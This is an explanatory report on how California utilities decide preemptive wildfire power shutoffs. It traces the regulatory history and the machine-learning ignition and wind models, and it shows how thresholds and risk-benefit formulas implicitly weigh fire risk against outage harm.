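# Specifying Objectives for AI-Assisted Preemptive Power Shutoffs: Fire Risk Against Outage Harm

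## What is a preemptive power shutoff, and who decides on one?

In a preemptive power shutoff, an electric utility cuts power to a line before or during dangerous fire weather so that the line cannot start a fire. In California, this is officially called a public safety power shutoff, or PSPS. The shutoff may last a few hours or several days. People on the line lose lights, refrigeration, and power for any medical devices they use at home, and sometimes also well water and phone service. A company officer decides whether to cut power, usually in the last hours before the wind arrives, with advice from meteorologists and computer model estimates of how likely each circuit is to start a fire.

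### How a power line starts a fire

Most overhead wires are bare metal. Air and insulators keep the current from reaching the pole, the ground or the next wire. A strong wind can blow a branch across two wires, swing them together, or snap a crossarm so that a live wire falls. Current then jumps the gap as an electric arc hot enough to melt metal, and sparks and molten droplets fall on whatever grows below. They go out in damp grass but may ignite dry grass, and the wind that damaged the line then spreads the fire. Fuses and circuit breakers cut the current only after the fault has begun, and a single arc can be enough to start a fire. A shutoff cuts the power before the wind damages the line, so a wire cannot arc even if it falls to the ground.

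Power lines start few wildfires but many of the worst, because the weather that causes line faults also makes fires spread fast. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's utility regulator, attributes less than 10 percent of reported wildfires to utility equipment, but roughly half of the most destructive fires in the state's history to power lines. A shutoff does not prevent fires from the other causes listed in the CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety*, which include debris burning, vehicles, campfires, lightning, arson and smoking. It may even cause a few fires. The San Diego Reader reported in 2009 that when San Diego's utility first proposed shutoffs, opponents argued that people without power would use candles, lanterns and portable generators, which they considered as much of a fire risk as the lines.

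### From San Diego's request to a statewide practice

In October 2007, dry offshore winds known as Santa Anas reportedly caused San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) power lines to start three fires. Two of the fires merged, burned 197,990 acres and 1,624 buildings, and killed two people, according to the CPUC's *Review of SDG&E's Power Shut-Off Plan*. The next year, SDG&E asked the CPUC to approve a plan for cutting power in such weather. Local opposition was strong. Raftery (2009), in *Supervisors Urge CPUC to Pull Plug on SDG&E Plan to Shut Off*, quoted a county supervisor who thought that cutting the power would put life and property at greater risk than leaving it on, and a water district official who expected her customers to lose their water within hours.

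The CPUC (2009) turned the plan down that September. Its decision, *Assignment of the Proceeding*, concluded that SDG&E had shown neither that the plan would reduce the number of wildfires nor that the benefits outweighed the "costs, burdens, and risks" to the people who would lose power. Even after the refusal, state law still let a utility cut power in an emergency to protect the public. Disability Rights Advocates, a legal organization, then petitioned the CPUC for a requirement to warn customers. In 2012 the CPUC granted the petition, confirmed SDG&E's authority to shut off power, and affirmed its own authority to judge afterwards whether a shutoff had been reasonable. The Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee's *Utility Wildfire Preparedness and Response* (2025), a background paper for state legislators, traces this history in detail.

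The fires of 2017 and 2018 spread the practice beyond San Diego. Southern California Edison (SCE) cut power to about 8,000 customers around the mountain town of Idyllwild in December 2017. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, decided to adopt shutoffs after fires north of San Francisco that autumn, some of which were started by utility equipment. The CPUC's *Resolution ESRB-8* (2018) extended the San Diego rules on warning and reporting to every investor-owned electric utility in the state. In November 2018, PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. More than 8,000 fires burned close to 2 million acres that year, and the CPUC (2019) called the season the most destructive on record. The regulator's attitude had also changed. Its president, Michael Picker, called San Diego's model successful and wanted other utilities to learn from it, according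 to Daily Energy Insider's *California Public Utilities Commission opens proceeding on utility de-energization*.

The shutoffs in late 2019 were much larger. The three large utilities cut power to more than 2.1 million customer accounts, and nearly 77,000 of the accounts that lost power that year served people who depended on electricity for medical needs, Utility Dive reported. After one long shutoff that began on October 26, PG&E found 328 instances of damage on its lines. The CPUC opened an investigation and later faulted all three companies for how they carried out the shutoffs.

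Regulators and utilities had presented the shutoff as a stopgap until the companies could strengthen or bury their lines, and for a while its use declined. PG&E cut off nobody in 2022, but it listed five shutoffs in 2024 and four between May and September 2026. In southern California, about 350,000 SCE customers were without power on January 8, 2025, during the windstorm that drove the Palisades and Eaton fires. Utilities in other western states, including Oregon, Nevada and Colorado, have also adopted the practice. In *Understanding Electric Utility Wildfire Emergency Response*, a guide for state regulators across the country, Raines (2025) treats the shutoff as an ordinary step in a utility's response to fire danger.

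### The companies and their overseers

PG&E serves northern and central California, SCE serves much of the south, and SDG&E serves the San Diego area. All three are investor-owned. According to the CPUC's *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*, the same shutoff rules cover three smaller companies: Liberty Utilities, Bear Valley Electric Service and PacifiCorp. The rules don't cover city-owned utilities such as the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power.

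The CPUC approves the rates that the investor-owned companies charge, writes the rules for shutoffs and reviews each one. Its Safety and Enforcement Division receives the companies' reports, investigates fires that involve their equipment and can take enforcement action. A separate agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), grew out of a CPUC division in July 2021. It reviews the wildfire mitigation plans in which each utility describes how it will keep its equipment from starting fires, including by shutting off power. Energy Safety adopted its latest guidelines for those plans on November 25, 2026.

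The utility, not any of these bodies, decides when to shut off the power. The CPUC's rules mostly cover who must be warned, when and how, and restoring power within 24 hours after the danger ends. The CPUC requires that a shutoff be a last resort but leaves the criteria for calling one largely to the utility, as the Assembly Utilities and Energy Committee observed.

At PG&E, a single officer in charge decides whether to shut off power. Raines explains that the company created the post specifically for shutoffs because it wanted a senior manager to be accountable for such a major decision and still able to make it quickly. The commander of the emergency operations center carries out the decision. The meteorologist in charge summarizes the forecasts and model results for the officer and may recommend a shutoff, but does not order one.

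### One shutoff, from forecast to restoration

The shutoff of May 17 and 18, 2026, was small, and PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) records it almost hour by hour.

On Wednesday, May 13, weather models showed a chance of gusty north winds that Sunday and Monday. PG&E opened its emergency operations center on the evening of May 14 and drew up a first list of power lines it might shut off. The lines ran along the west side of the Sacramento Valley and through the mountains north of San Francisco Bay, where the grass had dried or was drying fast. The National Weather Service issued a fire weather watch that day and raised it to a red flag warning, its notice of critical fire weather, on May 15. PG&E added lines farther south and began to alert customers.

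Some of those alerts went to customers on Medical Baseline, a rate program for people who need extra electricity because of a medical condition or device. PG&E called and texted them every hour until they responded, and sent an employee to the door if they did not. It did the same for customers outside the program who had told the company that they depend on a device or have a serious illness. In one case a locked gate kept the employee from reaching the door. Both groups belong to a wider regulatory category, people with access and functional needs (AFN), which also includes older, disabled and low-income people. Enrollment in Medical Baseline is voluntary, so a count of its members misses anyone who relies on a device at home but never signed up.

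PG&E decided to cut power at 5:40 on Sunday morning, citing gusty wind, low humidity, fire-spread simulations and live reports that several fires had already started. The shutoff affected 4,583 customers in 15 counties. Each customer is one active meter, so the number of people was larger. The customers included 232 on Medical Baseline, about one in twenty, and 220 critical facilities, a class that includes hospitals, fire stations and water systems. Twenty-five customers had received no warning. PG&E's system showed no valid contact details for them, which the company was still checking when it reported. Another 2,802 had received a warning and then a cancellation notice.

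PG&E kept the power on for about 32,000 customers by opening switches partway along 27 circuits. Otherwise, the shutoff could have been eight times as large.

Weather stations near the shut-off lines recorded gusts of up to 73 miles per hour. PG&E declared the first areas clear at 7:12 on Monday morning and the last at 2:45 that afternoon. It had to inspect the lines before switching them back on, because a fallen wire could start a fire once current returned. About 206 people and nine helicopters inspected some 1,051 miles of line. They found three pieces of damage (a broken crossarm, a broken insulator and a ground wire that had come loose from its pole) and one hazard, a balloon caught on a line. Restoration took about three hours on average after the all-clear, and everyone had power again within 24 hours.

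Any of the four finds might have caused an arc if the line had been live. PG&E simulated the fire that could have spread from each, but nobody can now observe whether one would have started. The figures on the outage's harm are 21 complaints, four of them about health or safety, and 1,252 visits to the six centers PG&E opened for people who needed to charge a device or pick up water and ice.

### A public record of hard choices

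This much detail exists about a minor event because the CPUC requires it. A utility must file a post-event report within ten days of a shutoff, in practice ten business days, which is why PG&E's is dated June 2. The CPUC safety division's *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026) requires the thresholds, forecasts and actual readings for every circuit, the alternatives the company considered, the number of Medical Baseline and other AFN customers who lost power, every failure to warn someone, all damage on the lines, and all complaints, defined as "any expression of grief, pain, or dissatisfaction." The company must also explain how it concluded that the benefit of the shutoff outweighed the risks to the public, and must quantify the harm. A vice president or higher-ranking officer signs the report under penalty of perjury.

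Utilities must explain in writing, case by case and within weeks, how they weighed one group's safety against another's. Few other organizations that make such trade-offs have to do this. The reports are public, in the CPUC's *ARCHIVED PSPS Post-Event Reports 2017-2023* and on the utilities' own websites. The record is one-sided, because the company that made the decision also writes the report, and nearly all the reports cover occasions when the power went off. One exception is PG&E's report on a windstorm in October 2022, when it prepared for a shutoff but did not carry it out.

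### Putting the choice into a formula

PG&E's models are decision aids, which recommend or rank shutoffs while a named person still makes the decision. To rank the options, a decision aid needs an objective function, a formula that scores each possible decision.

Suppose a circuit serves 1,000 customers and a shutoff would last 24 hours. That makes 1,440,000 customer minutes interrupted, the number of customers multiplied by the minutes each goes without power. If the line stays on, the forecast gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that it starts a fire that destroys 500 homes. The expected loss is then half a home. A simple objective function, in which the lower score is better, would be:

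score = *w* × (expected homes lost) + (customer minutes interrupted)

Here *w* is a weight, the number of customer minutes without power that we treat as equal in harm to the loss of one home. With *w* at 4 million, leaving the line on scores 2 million and cutting it scores 1.44 million, so the model's recommendation is to cut it. With *w* at 2 million, leaving the line on scores 1 million, so the recommendation is to leave it on. The wind, the line and the people are the same in both cases. The break-even point is 2.88 million, and somebody has to choose whether to set *w* above or below it.

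A constraint, unlike a weight, is a limit that a decision must respect regardless of the benefits of breaking it, for instance that no circuit is shut off until the company has reached every Medical Baseline customer on it. A heavier weight on those customers' outage minutes would only raise the level of fire risk at which the model would cut their power, whereas the constraint applies however high the risk is. The formula above also leaves out deaths, smoke and the household with an oxygen concentrator, so an optimizer using it would not account for those harms.

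The 1 in 1,000 figure is the hardest part of the example. When the officer in charge ordered the shutoff on May 17, thousands of households and businesses were certain to lose power, but no one knew whether any line would have sparked if left on. A shutoff imposes a certain harm to avoid an unlikely one that could be far larger. If no fire follows, it is hard to tell whether the shutoff prevented one or none would have started anyway.

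Competent people disagree about preemptive shutoffs. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power considered them for its wildfire plan and rejected them because it judged that the harm to its customers' health, safety and quality of life outweighs the benefit. SCE, whose lines surround the city, cuts power in the same winds. The two utilities may face different odds of a fire, and they may also place different weights on an hour without power. In the invented case, a fire risk of 1 in 500 would lead even the model with the lower weight to recommend a shutoff, so an outsider who sees only the decisions cannot tell whether the odds or the weights explain the difference.

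## How do utilities decide today, and what does machine learning contribute?

PG&E, SCE and SDG&E all publish the conditions under which they consider a shutoff. Nearly all of these conditions describe fire danger, such as wind speed, how dry the vegetation is and how fast a fire would spread. Machine learning supplies some of the numbers, mainly wind forecasts and estimates of how likely a line is to fail and start a fire. People set the thresholds and order the shutoffs. Each threshold implies how many hours without power are worth accepting to save one house, though that figure does not appear in the published criteria.

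### PG&E's minimum fire conditions

PG&E looks first at its distribution lines, the local lines that run close to homes and are generally more vulnerable to wind than high-voltage transmission lines. It checks the forecast in small cells of 0.7 square kilometers, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026). Within the areas that the company classes as high fire risk, it considers a shutoff only where all of these conditions hold:

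- sustained wind above 19 miles per hour
- relative humidity below 30 percent
- moisture below 9 percent in small dead twigs and below 12 percent in dead branches one to three inches thick
- a vegetation greenness index below 0.36
- a chance above 0.20 that a fire, once started, would become large or catastrophic

The last figure comes from PG&E's Fire Potential Index, a model that combines weather, the moisture of living and dead vegetation, vegetation type and terrain. PG&E also considers federal fire weather warnings.

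These conditions are constraints on the shutoff, so PG&E does not cut power in still or damp air, no matter how many homes a fire could reach. The company also sets a minimum event size by requiring the criteria to hold in more than 140 cells that contain overhead distribution lines, or about 98 square kilometers.

### Three ways to qualify for a shutoff

Once the minimum conditions hold, any one of three further criteria can bring a line into the shutoff. The main one is a catastrophic fire probability. To calculate it, PG&E starts with two machine-learning models that together estimate the chance of an ignition at a given place and hour:

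P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition given an outage)

PG&E trained the outage model on every hour since 2008 at each location, with a record of whether an unplanned outage occurred. The data include more than 650,000 outages. The model's inputs include wind speed, turbulence, the height of trees that could strike the line, the age of the poles, soil moisture and the location's outage history. PG&E trained the second model on every outage since 2015, with a record of whether it started a fire. That model's inputs include temperature, the dryness of the air and vegetation, the slope of the ground, and whether the line's protective devices were on special safety settings.

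Splitting the probability in two is useful because outages are far more common than ignitions, so the first model can be fitted to many more events. PG&E updates both models every year and gives recent years more weight, so that the estimates reflect new equipment and tree trimming. But a line that is off cannot have an unplanned outage, so each shutoff removes some of the windiest hours from the record of how live lines behave.

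PG&E then multiplies the ignition probability by the Fire Potential Index. If the lines in one cell have a 2 percent chance of an outage in a certain hour, and 1 percent of outages in such weather start a fire, the chance of an ignition is 1 in 5,000. If a quarter of such fires would become catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophic fire is 1 in 20,000. PG&E expresses the result on its own scale rather than as a probability, and the threshold for a shutoff on that scale is 6.

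PG&E also raises its estimate of catastrophic fire probability wherever an inspector has tagged a dangerous tree or faulty equipment that hasn't been fixed. The increase depends on the repair's priority. A line awaiting repair can therefore qualify for a shutoff in weaker wind than an identical line in good order.

The remaining criterion, extreme fire behavior, does not depend on the ignition models. Technosylva, a wildfire modeling company, runs more than 100 million simulated fires a day for PG&E, covering the next five days in three-hour steps. PG&E looks for places where a simulated fire would spread faster than about 0.375 miles per hour, with flames more than 10 feet long, during its first eight hours. It chose these two measures because its internal studies found that they best matched the damage and deaths in past fires.

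A line in such a place can lose power even if its equipment is unlikely to fail. PG&E's reason is that some ignitions are too rare or irregular to forecast well, such as those caused by an animal, a vehicle or flying debris hitting a line. The criterion guards against errors in the ignition estimate, but it also means that a low estimate is not enough to keep the power on.

### Separate rules for transmission lines

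Transmission lines carry power at high voltage over long distances, and shutting one off can black out places far from the fire danger. PG&E applies the same minimum conditions to these lines but uses different failure models. One estimates the chance that wind will break each tower or pole, based on past wind speeds, past outages and inspection results. Another uses aerial laser scans to find trees that are tall enough to hit the wires and have a clear path to them. PG&E combines each model's results with the Fire Potential Index. Here too, it considers extreme fire behavior and known defects.

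PG&E must then check the plan with the California Independent System Operator, which runs the state's high-voltage grid, to find out whether the shutoff would endanger supply to other utilities. This check can take several hours and may change the list of lines. The May 2026 shutoff involved no transmission lines, while the one in July involved two.

### Southern California Edison's wind triggers

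Southern California Edison (SCE) bases its shutoff decisions on a fire index and the wind speed, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026). The index runs from 1 to 17 and combines wind, the dryness of the air and several measures of vegetation. SCE's weather models, some of which use machine learning, forecast these inputs every hour on a grid of two-kilometer squares. During an event, the company compares the forecast index with the live one and uses whichever is higher.

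SCE's usual threshold is 13, which it derived by analyzing past fires. The threshold is 12 along the coast, where the company calculated that 13 would leave a higher ignition risk than elsewhere. It is 11 on Catalina Island, because residents have few ways out and firefighters have limited resources. SCE also sets lower thresholds where its fire scientists see a greater threat to life and property.

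The wind trigger depends on the type of line. These are the starting values:

| Type of line | Sustained wind (mph) | Gusts (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution, bare wire | 31 | 46 |
| Distribution, fully insulated wire | 40 | 58 |
| Subtransmission | 56 | 68 |
| Transmission | 68 | 82 |

The values for bare wire match the National Weather Service's wind advisory level, at which debris and vegetation may become airborne. The values for insulated wire, which the utilities call covered conductor, match the agency's high wind warning level, at which equipment may break. SCE started from structural design ratings for the larger lines.

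SCE then adjusts the trigger for each circuit based on the forecast fire index, defects that a patrol found in the past week, and the damage that a simulated fire would do. It also adjusts for conditions that affect the whole event, such as the availability of firefighters and the number of circuits it must manage at once. For transmission lines, these adjustments can lower the trigger to a sustained wind of 51 miles per hour. Operators may also cut power earlier if the wind has reached a set percentage of the trigger and is still rising.

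Even so, SCE normally waits for live readings. Its "high risk status" rules allow it to act earlier, based on a forecast, for lines that could start an urban conflagration (a fire that spreads through a built-up area) and lines whose equipment may not withstand strong wind. The second group keeps this status only until SCE has assessed the equipment and made any repairs.

If the forecast sustained wind for one of these distribution lines exceeds 40 miles per hour, SCE may cut the power once the wind is rising and has reached 25 miles per hour, or 35 in gusts. For transmission lines, the forecast must exceed 56 miles per hour, and SCE cuts the power near the start of the dangerous period. The power stays off until crews have inspected the line at the end of the event. These rules reduce the chance that a sudden gust arrives before operators act, but customers may lose power even if the wind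 never reaches the forecast speed.

### San Diego's alert speeds and WiNGS-Ops

SDG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Group Report* (2025) lists four things the company's meteorologists check first: whether the National Weather Service has indicated that critical fire weather is possible, whether the regional center that coordinates firefighting has done so, whether SDG&E's own fire index reaches 14, and whether the wind is likely to reach the "alert speed" at any of the company's weather stations.

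The index is the sum of scores for grass, other vegetation and weather, and runs from zero to 17. SDG&E chose 14 because in past data that level corresponds to a potential for fires of more than 1,000 acres. Alert speeds vary with the location, its wind history, the vegetation and the condition of the equipment. SDG&E sets higher alert speeds for lines with insulated wire but can still shut them off. In January 2025, it raised the alert speed to 50 miles per hour on two sections with such wire, then cut power to both when nearby gusts reached 53 and 60. According to SDG&E's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Pre-Season Report* (2026), the company expects alert speeds to rise as it insulates more lines, although even upgraded overhead lines will remain subject to shutoffs.

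Machine learning has its largest role in a tool called WiNGS-Ops (Wildfire Next Generation System, Operations). PA Consulting's *WiNGS-Planning Assurance Report* (2023) described this tool as having a strong machine-learning component, while a related tool for planning investments then used none. For each section of line that may lose power, WiNGS-Ops estimates the chances that equipment fails and that the failure ignites a fire. It combines these with Technosylva's simulations to estimate the wildfire risk, and it also calculates the risk from the shutoff. It then identifies the gust speed above which a shutoff would probably leave the public better off. Specialists review the results before and during the event with the incident commander, who runs the response.

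### Where people exercise judgment

The models produce a list of candidates for shutoff, and meteorologists revise it. At PG&E, the meteorologists usually issue a new list once a day, after comparing the company's forecasts with outside models and speaking with federal forecasters. Starting 12 hours before the planned shutoff, they rely on live readings rather than forecasts. The officer in charge then decides whether to cut power.

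PG&E's account leaves some doubt about how far the criteria bind that officer. In its flowchart, PG&E turns off the power if a line meets any of the three criteria. In the accompanying text, PG&E says that no single threshold requires a shutoff, but that a high ignition probability together with a high Fire Potential Index will always warrant one. The models probably have the most influence earlier, when PG&E draws up the list. An officer can take a line off the list, but is unlikely to consider one that met none of the thresholds.

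SCE more often bases the decision on a live wind reading. Before the shutoff of July 15, 2026, the company had 11 circuits on its list and had warned 5,587 customers based on the forecast. It then cut power to 453 customers on three of those circuits, based largely on the wind that day.

A good ignition model cannot make up for a bad wind forecast. In January 2025, SDG&E warned roughly 75,000 customers of a possible shutoff and cut off fewer than a third of them. Its forecasts had put the strongest winds of the first two days in the wrong places. SDG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026) attributed the event's "overly broad" scope to mountain winds that weather models handle poorly.

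In July 2026, PG&E's forecast crossed its shutoff thresholds only about two days ahead, and the utility missed the 48-to-72-hour window for warning local agencies. Wind off the ocean is normally too damp to meet PG&E's minimum conditions for a shutoff, but an unusual weather pattern had dried it out. PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers, and its crews found no damage on the lines afterwards.

SDG&E is trying to quantify this uncertainty. In 2025 it added a forecast that starts from a publicly available AI weather model, and it began work on an ensemble, a set of 100 slightly different forecasts. If 30 of the 100 show gusts above a line's alert speed, the meteorologist can report a chance of roughly 30 percent instead of a single wind speed. Somebody must still decide whether 30 percent is high enough to justify a shutoff. After a practice exercise in 2025, SDG&E concluded that its officers,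 meteorologists and WiNGS-Ops team should keep working on how they make such decisions together.

### A threshold is an unstated weight

Let *p* be the chance that a line starts a fire if it stays on, *L* the loss from that fire, and *H* the harm from the outage, with *L* and *H* in the same unit. Leaving the line on carries an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Cutting it brings the harm *H* for certain. A utility that wants to minimize expected harm should cut the power when:

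*p* × *L* > *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / *L*

The fraction *H* / *L* is a threshold for the probability of a fire, so anyone who sets such a threshold also sets a ratio between the two harms. A utility that cuts power whenever the chance of a fire exceeds 1 in 1,000 acts as if the fire would be 1,000 times as bad as the outage. If it lowers the threshold to 1 in 2,000, it acts as if the fire would be 2,000 times as bad, even if its engineers regard the change as purely technical.

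In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to the break-even weight of 2.88 million customer minutes per home. Halving the threshold to 1 in 2,000 doubles the weight to 5.76 million.

A single threshold for all circuits also implies different weights on different circuits. Suppose a second circuit serves 100 customers instead of 1,000, and a fire there would destroy the same 500 homes. The shutoff causes 144,000 customer minutes of outage. If a home is still worth 2.88 million minutes, the utility should shut off this circuit when the fire risk reaches 1 in 10,000. If the utility waits until the risk reaches 1 in 1,000, it values a home at only 288,000 minutes, a tenth of the value it used on the larger circuit.

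PG&E's threshold of 6 is uniform in this way. It reflects how likely a catastrophic fire is, but not how many people would lose power. SCE's thresholds vary, mostly in ways consistent with the break-even rule. A lower threshold makes sense on Catalina because a fire there could be especially deadly, which makes *L* larger. A higher wind trigger makes sense for insulated wire because it is less likely to start a fire at a given wind speed. But all of these adjustments concern *p* or *L*. None of the three companies lists a rule that raises a circuit's trigger because many of its customers depend on medical devices.

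The utilities considered outages when they chose their criteria. PG&E used 31 years of weather data to develop its thresholds and tested how different minimum conditions would change the number of shutoffs and their total effect on customers. Stricter criteria would have meant fewer outages but more fire risk, so by choosing its criteria, the company in effect decided how much weight to give each. But it considered the harm to customers as a total for the whole system, which gives little information about any particular circuit.

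SCE's use of weather service warning levels raises a different difficulty. A wind advisory marks the wind speed at which debris may start to fly. Using it as a starting point for shutoffs helps determine the balance between fire risk and outage harm, although it was not designed for that purpose.

Outsiders can rarely calculate from the published criteria how much weight a utility gives fire risk against outage harm. To infer it from a wind trigger of 31 miles per hour, they would need to know how likely the line is to start a fire at that speed and how bad the fire would be. Explanations based mainly on hazard readings have also failed to satisfy the regulator. In June 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission (2025) cited SDG&E for an inadequate account of an earlier event. That account relied on a weather service forecast, fire indices and expected winds.

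The size of *L* is also open to argument. In *Prepared Direct Testimony of Jonathan T. Woldemariam*, Woldemariam (2026) argued on behalf of SDG&E that planners should not rely on average outcomes, because a few extreme fires cause most of the losses. His testimony concerned long-term grid investment and listed fewer and smaller shutoffs among the company's aims. But giving extreme fires extra weight in a shutoff decision would raise *L* and so lower the threshold for cutting power.

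WiNGS-Ops comes closest to applying the break-even rule directly. The chance of a fire rises with the wind, so at some gust speed the expected loss from a fire equals the harm from the outage. The tool estimates that speed for each section of line, using estimates of both harms. People who can inspect the model can therefore see how it weights them.

PG&E and SCE compare the two harms in a separate step, after the fire criteria have produced a list of circuits. Each calculates a risk-benefit ratio, the modeled harm from a wildfire divided by the modeled harm from the shutoff. The ratio was above one, which favors a shutoff, for all 31 circuits on PG&E's list in May 2026 and for every circuit on SCE's list that July. PG&E's meteorologist may still recommend a shutoff when the ratio is below one, on the grounds that an eight-hour simulation can greatly understate the damage from a fire that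 burns for days. The comparison covers only circuits already on the list, so a circuit that falls just short of the fire criteria stays energized even if it has very few customers and a shutoff there would do almost no harm.

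## What values are built into the utilities' risk-benefit calculations?

The risk-benefit ratios that SCE and PG&E publish compare the harm of a shutoff with the harm of a fire that has already started. The inputs the companies list do not include the chance that the line starts a fire. Both companies put values on deaths, lost hours of power and money, and SCE publishes enough of its numbers to convert all three into dollars. By SCE's figures, a day without power does about $4,200 of harm per customer, including roughly $300 for illness and death. Changing these values would rarely change the result, because the assumption that a fire starts has a much larger effect.

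### SCE's formula

Southern California Edison scores both harms with a multi-attribute value function (MAVF), a method that combines safety, reliability and money into one unitless score using fixed weights and ranges. These were its settings in July 2026:

| Harm | Unit | Weight | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Index of deaths and serious injuries | 50% | 0 to 100 |
| Reliability | Customer minutes interrupted | 25% | 0 to 2 billion |
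| Money | Dollars | 25% | 0 to 5 billion |

All three scales are linear, so twice the harm adds twice as much to the score:

score = 0.50 × (safety index / 100) + 0.25 × (customer minutes / 2 billion) + 0.25 × (dollars / 5 billion)

About 24 hours before the dangerous weather is due, SCE calculates this score twice for each circuit on its list, once for a wildfire and once for the shutoff. It then divides the wildfire score by the shutoff score.

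To estimate the harm from a shutoff, SCE assumes that every customer on the circuit loses power for 24 hours and loses $250. It estimates deaths and serious injuries from the rates per customer minute in past blackouts. It then multiplies that estimate by a factor for each circuit, which is higher where more of the customers have access and functional needs or run critical facilities.

To estimate the harm from a fire, SCE uses a Technosylva simulation of how a fire near the circuit would spread over 24 hours. SCE counts the people, buildings and acres inside the simulated footprint. It assigns each building an average replacement value and each acre a cost for firefighting and restoration. It also assumes the fire would cut power to every customer on the circuit for 24 hours.

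### The price of a minute and of a death

Safety has half the weight in SCE's calculation, but the importance of each harm also depends on its range. One dollar adds 0.25 / 5 billion to the score. One customer minute without power adds 0.25 / 2 billion, which is 2.5 times as much, so SCE treats it as equal to $2.50, or $150 an hour. One unit of the safety index adds 0.50 / 100, the same as $100 million. If SCE had set the top of the reliability range at 1 billion minutes instead of 2 billion, a minute would count as $5 with the same weights.

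SCE does not state in its report how many serious injuries it treats as equal to one death. If one unit of the index is one death, the company values a death at $100 million. For comparison, US transportation officials have in recent years used roughly $13 million as the value of a statistical life, the total that a large group of people would pay for a safety improvement expected to prevent one death among them.

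These exchange rates give the modeled harm of a one-day shutoff to each customer:

- $3,600 for 1,440 minutes without power
- $250 in financial losses
- about $308 for deaths and injuries, before the circuit's multiplier

SCE does not publish the last figure, but it can be calculated by subtracting the other two from the shutoff scores. It corresponds to one unit of the safety index for every 325,000 customers who lose power for a day. The total is about $4,160. Lost minutes account for 87 percent of it and safety for only 7 percent, despite safety's larger weight. Safety's share is small because the rate of death and injury that SCE estimates from past blackouts is low, so better evidence could change that share.

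SCE's total for an outage is not obviously too low. The $250 comes from the value of lost load, an estimate of what undelivered electricity is worth to the customer who lost it. SCE adds the $3,600 to that, so its total is more than 15 times its own estimate of the customer's financial loss.

The multiplier for vulnerable customers and critical facilities has little effect because it applies only to the safety term. In July 2026 it ranged from 1.00 to 1.34. The highest value, on the Kinsey circuit, raised the modeled harm of the shutoff by about 2.5 percent and lowered the circuit's ratio from roughly 255 to 248. On Clarinet, the circuit with the lowest ratio, the multiplier was 1.21 and would have had to be about 280 to bring the ratio down to one.

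### How SCE values a fire

SCE published fire scores for ten of the eleven circuits on its July list, along with the number of buildings, acres and people in each simulated footprint. It does not publish the exact formula, but after conversion to dollars, this one reproduces all ten scores to within about 0.1 percent:

fire harm = $1.565 million × buildings + $2,336 × acres + $3,600 × customers on the circuit

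Buildings make up most of the total in every case. At $2.50 a minute, one building counts as much as 626,000 customer minutes without power, or about 435 customers without power for a day. This ratio plays the same role as the weight *w* in the earlier invented example, where the model's recommendation changed at 2.88 million minutes per home.

The number of people in the fire's path seems to have no separate effect on the score. The simulated fire on the Concepcion circuit reached 76 buildings and 10 people, while the one on Clarinet reached 79 buildings and 570 people. Both scores fit the same amount per building, although SCE says its estimate of deaths and injuries depends on the population a fire would reach. The tool may estimate casualties from the number of buildings, in which case the $1.565 million per building covers both replacement costs and deaths. A fire that threatened a crowded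 campground with few buildings would then get a low score.

### PG&E's change to dollars

In June 2025, PG&E also used an MAVF. By May 2026, PG&E had switched to the cost-benefit approach, the CPUC's later method, which turns safety and reliability harms into dollars. SCE was still using the older scoring method that July. PG&E kept the same types of input when it switched, though it took its cost per burned building from a 2024 filing instead of one from 2020. The current version has these parts:

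| Harm | From the fire | From the shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Largest simulated number of people affected × a death rate from past fires | Customer minutes × deaths per million customer minutes |
| Reliability | Not counted | Customer minutes × critical customer factor |
| Money | Largest simulated number of buildings affected × cost per building | (Share of the cost of carrying out the shutoff + cost per customer) × critical customer factor |

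PG&E measures safety in equivalent fatalities, which count an injury as a fraction of a death. It estimates the number of equivalent fatalities per million customer minutes of outage from its own shutoffs of 2019 to 2021 and six other large outages, including the 2003 Northeast blackout and the outage caused by Hurricane Irma in 2017. Unlike SCE, which assumes that each outage lasts 24 hours, PG&E uses the forecast length.

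The critical customer factor raises the harm assigned to customers at greater risk in an outage, such as those on Medical Baseline. PG&E applies it to lost minutes and money but not to deaths, while SCE applies its multiplier only to safety. PG&E's choice gives the factor more influence if, as at SCE, lost minutes make up most of the harm. But it gives a household with a ventilator the same estimated death rate as any other, although the danger to health is the main reason to treat them differently. PG&E's description of the tool omits the size of the factor and the dollar values of a death and a lost minute, so readers can derive SCE's exchange rates between these harms but not PG&E's.

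PG&E's use of the largest simulated impacts raises its estimate of a fire's harm. Simulating only the first eight hours and leaving out the power outages that the fire would cause both lower the estimate.

PG&E also uses what it calls non-linear scaling, which gives extra weight to rare, catastrophic events. It does not publish the curve in its post-event report, but a hypothetical one shows the effect. Suppose the fire would do 13 times as much harm as the shutoff, and PG&E raised each harm to the power of 1.2 before comparing them. The ratio would rise from 13 to about 22. Scaling of this kind favors a shutoff whenever the fire would do more harm than the shutoff.

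### San Diego's two-part fire risk

SDG&E's planning model, which Woldemariam described to the CPUC in June 2026, separates the likelihood of a fire from its consequences. The likelihood depends on the chance that equipment fails and the chance that the failure starts a fire. The model converts the consequences into dollars. It uses the ICE Calculator, a tool that draws on surveys of electricity customers, to estimate the cost of the power interruptions a fire would cause.

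The planning model includes a risk-aversion factor that gives extra weight to extreme losses. SDG&E tests how the model's results change when this factor changes. WiNGS-Ops, the company's tool for shutoff decisions, also accounts for the chance of ignition.

### The chance of ignition

The CPUC's framework for utility risk defines the risk of an event as its likelihood multiplied by its consequences. The fire side of SCE's ratio includes only the consequences. In the last term of the formula above, each customer's day without power adds $3,600 to the fire side, the same as on the shutoff side. If SCE had multiplied the fire's harm by a 1 percent chance of ignition, that day would add $36.

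SCE estimates how likely its equipment is to fail, but it says this probability "does not directly affect" its wind thresholds for a shutoff, because it considers any fire in high wind and dry vegetation an unacceptable risk.

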